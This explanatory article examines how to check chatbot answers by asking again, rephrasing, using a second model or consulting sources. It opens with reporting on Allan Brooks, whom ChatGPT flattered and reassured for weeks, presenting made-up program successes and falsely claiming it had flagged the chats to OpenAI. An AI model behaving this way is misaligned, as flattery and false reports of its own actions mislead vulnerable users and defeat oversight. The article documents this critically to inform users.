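Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. He then discussed his own ideas about mathematics, which ChatGPT's replies praised as revolutionary. When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, eight hours after his first question, ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". The New York Times analysed the transcript, and its account appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

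Over three weeks, Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Futurism describes this as one repeated question, but the newspaper does not say that he always used the same words. He came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could break the encryption protecting payments around the world. He warned computer security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency.

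The 50 reassurances shared several causes. Brooks asked for them in a long conversation that had already presented his ideas as important. Starting a new conversation might not have helped, because ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who reviewed the transcript, said that a fresh chat is "actually not fresh" when this feature is on. Training on people's ratings also makes models more likely to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model might reassure a user whether or not the user's theory is right.

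Repetition was only one of the things that kept Brooks convinced. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT at first wrote real programs, then presented made-up successes when the programs made little progress. A close friend also became excited about the discovery. Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real, which suggests that no single reassurance removed his doubts for long.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the chat records and found that ChatGPT had also repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversations to OpenAI. *AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune's Chinese edition, describes his findings. Brooks could not see what happened inside the company, so he could not test the claim by asking ChatGPT again.

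During the three weeks, Brooks skipped meals, slept too little and neglected his work. He later told Michigan Public (2026) that he had felt deep shame and had suicidal thoughts, and that he was in therapy. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. It is therefore hard to say whether the same replies would have affected most other users as strongly.

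Nearly all the experts Brooks contacted ignored him, and none confirmed his discovery. He asked ChatGPT once more whether he might have been misled, and it answered, "The work is sound." He then described the project to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT with this estimate, and after a long exchange it said that the discovery was not real. The reporters also consulted the mathematician Terence Tao, who found neither the formulas nor the programs convincing.

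Gemini might have given a better answer because it was a different model or because it had not seen the earlier conversation. The reporters gave excerpts from the chat to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and had each write the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. The fresh start seems to have mattered more than the change of model. But each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages, and Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini. A more direct test would be to give ChatGPT the summary Brooks gave Gemini, in a new conversation with memory off.

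## How asking again compares with other checks

When Allan Brooks took his discovery from ChatGPT to Gemini, he changed both the model and the conversation. A check can expose a repeated error only if it removes whatever causes the model to repeat it. The table lists five common checks, from least to most likely to remove that cause.

| Check | Shared cause it removes | What the answers can still share |
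|---|---|---|
| Asking again in the same conversation | None | The earlier answer, the wording and the model |
| Asking in a new conversation | The earlier answer and the rest of the conversation | The wording and the model |
| Rephrasing in a new conversation | The exact wording | The model and the question's assumptions |
| Asking a different model | What only the first model learned | Training text and the question's assumptions |
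| Consulting an independent source | The models themselves | Errors that the source and the training text have in common |

This order is an inference from separate experiments, since none of them tried all five checks on the same errors.

### With and without the first answer in view

Asking again in the same conversation ranks lowest because the model can still see its first answer, which Gemma never changed without advice.

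A new conversation with memory off removes this influence, along with anything misleading that the user wrote earlier, so it can expose an error that started in the conversation. A self-consistent error will still go undetected, because by definition the model repeats it each time the question is asked. In the earlier worked example, a sixth matching answer raises the probability of being right only from 0.794 to 0.797.

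### Rephrasing the question

A model may give a wrong answer because of a particular phrase in the question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how often wording matters by giving 13 models several versions of the same factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and software removed those that stayed too close to the original wording or changed the question's meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the software 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, about whether the two questions meant the same thing.

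Rephrasing usually changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases. Up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained at least two different grades. Both maximums came from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the test, on mathematics problems. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 14% and 30% on SimpleQA's factual questions, and 3% and 15% on school mathematics.

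These figures only approximate how often answers changed. Answers to factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a change from a wrong date to "I don't know" counted as a conflict, but a change from one wrong date to another did not. A more detailed table in the same work also implies a conflict rate of about 39% for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, not 30%.

In that table, GPT-4.1 answered 38% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. Of the questions it missed, it answered 20% correctly under at least one paraphrase, but only 7% under most of them. A user who rephrased a missed question several times would therefore seldom see the right answer in most of the replies.

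A change in grade is only a weak sign that the first answer was wrong, because the grade changed on 42% of the questions that GPT-4.1 first missed and on 34% of those it first got right. Knowing only that the grade stayed the same would raise the probability that the answer was right from 38% to about 41%. A user who compares the answers themselves should learn more, because two different wrong dates get the same grade but still conflict.

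Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding so that they could attribute changes in the answers to the wording rather than to random sampling. But this makes it hard to tell how much rephrasing adds to repeating the same question. When two answers are almost equally probable, a new wording may change which one ranks first, but repeated sampling at temperature 1 would have revealed both. They did not test whether paraphrasing changes errors that persist across repeated samples. Rephrasing ranks higher in the table mainly because it removes one more cause that repeated answers share, the exact wording of the question.

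An answer can stay the same across paraphrases and still be wrong, because the model may have learned a false claim that it connects with every version of the question, or because the question may contain a false assumption. "When did she win the prize?" and "In what year did she receive the award?" both assume that she won. Faghih and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to keep such assumptions. A user can test this assumption by asking whether she ever won the prize.

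Having the model rephrase the question itself is a different method, and it can produce more wrong answers. In a further test, Faghih and colleagues told models to write several paraphrases and then give one final answer. GPT-3.5-turbo's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong ones.

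### Asking a different model

A second model can expose an error caused by a quirk of the first model's training. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of them.

Other researchers have found much more overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with data on 71 models from Helm and 349 from a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on the HuggingFace leaderboard. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

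These results are compatible with Tan's because the two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama answered correctly, and they counted an error as shared only if Llama also repeated it consistently. Kim and colleagues left out every question that either model got right and compared one answer from each model.

One pair of models could produce both kinds of result. Suppose the first model repeats an error on 100 questions. The second gets 30 of these wrong, and on 18 of the 30 it gives the same wrong answer as the first. By Kim's measure, the models agree on 60% of their shared failures. If the second model gives that answer in every sample on ten of the 18 questions, the overlap by Tan's measure is 10% of the original 100.

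The question format also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. Helm's questions had three wrong options each, while a wrong answer to an open question can be almost anything. As Kim and colleagues note, some wrong options are also closer to the truth than others, so two models may choose the same one for that reason rather than because they learned the same false claim.

To interpret a second model's agreement with a repeated answer, a user needs to know how often that model would agree if the answer were wrong. If the second model confirms right answers 75% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, its agreement raises the probability in the worked example from 0.794 to 0.97. If it confirms wrong ones 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.88. Either result is far more informative than a sixth sample from the first model.

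How often models share an error also depends on the kind of error. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust that referred to things that did not exist. About 55% of the invented modules (named units of code) came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The researchers think that gaps in the training data may lead different models to invent the same module. So even if two chatbots recommend the same module, a programmer should still check that it exists.

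Models' forecasts overlap heavily as well. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts leaves about 85% of the variance of one model's error:

$$\frac{1 + 2 \times 0.77}{3} \approx 0.85$$

Averaging three forecasters with uncorrelated errors would leave 33% of a single forecaster's error variance. Some of the correlation between forecasters' errors arises because a surprising outcome makes them all miss in the same direction, even if none made a mistake. But surprising outcomes affect human forecasters too, and earlier research found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among them. A second model may therefore add less to a forecast than to a factual answer.

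When checking an answer with a second model, choosing one from another company helps somewhat. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after Kim and colleagues accounted for characteristics such as accuracy and architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. Models from different companies can still give nearly all the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

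An accurate second model can still be the better choice, because it makes fewer errors that the first model could share. Tan and colleagues tested this indirectly by training a classifier on a second model's internal values as it read Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Combining this classifier with one trained on Qwen's own internal values raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845 with small second models, and to between 0.869 and 0.879 with large ones. At each size, a second model from a different family scored about 0.01 higher than one from Qwen's family. Chatbot users can't see internal values, so these exact gains don't apply to asking a second chatbot.

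The second model should receive the question without the first conversation, because Gemini and Claude also encouraged Brooks when reporters gave them excerpts from his chat.

### Showing users where samples differ

Comparing several long answers takes effort, and some designers have tried to make it easier. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023), an early tool for this, shows one answer and splits it into short claims. It turns each claim into a question, searches the model's other samples for answers, and uses coloured bars to show how many support or contradict the claim. Users can open the relevant sentences or edit the main answer and see the bars change.

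Ten people used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo lawn ornament. One participant saw that more than half of the samples gave 1936 as his birth year and kept it. Most samples named Leominster, Massachusetts, as his birthplace, but one named Worcester. The participant therefore changed the text to say only that he was born in Massachusetts, which was safer than choosing a town.

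All ten participants said that in ordinary chat windows they would never deliberately ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In an earlier study with five people, one participant planned to trust the model if the first three samples agreed, and said they would inspect only three even if ten were available. The people in both studies found comparing answers tiring, so a tool that compares them could lead people to catch more contradictions.

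The same display could also strengthen belief in a repeated error, since RELIC shows a false claim as well supported if every sample contains it. Blue bars mark text that the samples support, and one participant "felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue" after editing the text. Someone could therefore change a true claim to a false one that matches the samples and feel reassured. But the same participant had seen models make errors confidently, and so was wary of consistent answers and wanted evidence from other sources.

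The participants rated RELIC 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use and their confidence when using it 4.6. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether RELIC made participants' judgments more accurate or increased their belief in false claims.

### Showing users the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check AI answers against a source. Their 162 participants judged answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

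| Support | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 4.1 | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 4.3 | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 5.4 | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates that follow from the others. Accuracy and acceptance both include the right answers that people accepted, so these cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong and participants caught a share *w* of them, then:

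$$\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance} = 0.3\,(2w - 1)$$

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly, but there was a large difference in how many errors they missed. People who read the explanations accepted most of the wrong answers, but made up for it by accepting nearly every right one. They also trusted the AI's answers more than the other groups did, but were no more confident in their own judgments.

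At these speeds, users would take about 76 minutes to check 100 answers with the full articles and 42 minutes with the explanations. With the full articles, they would catch about ten more of the 30 wrong answers. With the three paragraphs, they would take about 55 minutes and catch slightly more errors than with the full articles, but they would also reject more right answers. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanations.

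Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. This may have made the explanations unusually harmful, and a model that compared the evidence for and against an answer might mislead people less. Still, the experiment shows that people can trust a wrong answer more when a second AI supports it, much as they might when repeated samples agree.

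None of these times include finding a source, because the researchers supplied one. Outside an experiment, having to find a source may put users off checking. Even when answers from the fictional model Theta came with links, people seldom clicked on them. Asking again is quick, so it can help users decide which answers to look up first. The time needed to read a source is easier to justify when an error would have serious consequences.

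### One wrong title and five checks

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models were asked "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" and that none gave the correct title or year (2001). This section applies each check to a hypothetical chatbot that gives the same wrong title every time it is asked.

If the user asks again in the same conversation, the chatbot can read its first answer and will probably repeat it. In a new conversation with memory off, it can't see that answer but still gives the same title, because the error comes from what it has learned.

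The user then rewords the question, asking what Kalai called his doctoral thesis. If the chatbot gives a different title, its answer depends on the wording, but the user still doesn't know which title is right, if either is. If it gives the same title, the user can rule out only an error caused by the original wording. The chatbot might have learned to connect Kalai with the title of one of his articles, and it would then make that mistake however the user worded the question.

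A different model might give the right title, but all three models in the real test failed, so the user can't count on it. If the second model gives another wrong title, the disagreement still shows that at least one model is wrong. Matching titles would be better evidence than matching multiple-choice answers, because there are many more possible titles. But both models could have learned the same mistake from one web page.

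Finally, the user looks for the dissertation in the catalogue of the university that awarded the degree. The record gives the correct title and the year 2001, as does the title page, which is a better source. The user has to read one of them directly, since a chatbot asked to report what the catalogue contains could make another mistake. If the search finds nothing, the user should try another catalogue before drawing a conclusion. The user should not assume that the chatbot has access to something the search missed, as Steven Schwartz did when he could not find the court decision. A recent online biography would be a weaker source, because its author might have used a chatbot. The title page dates from 2001, before such chatbots existed, so it cannot contain an error copied from one.
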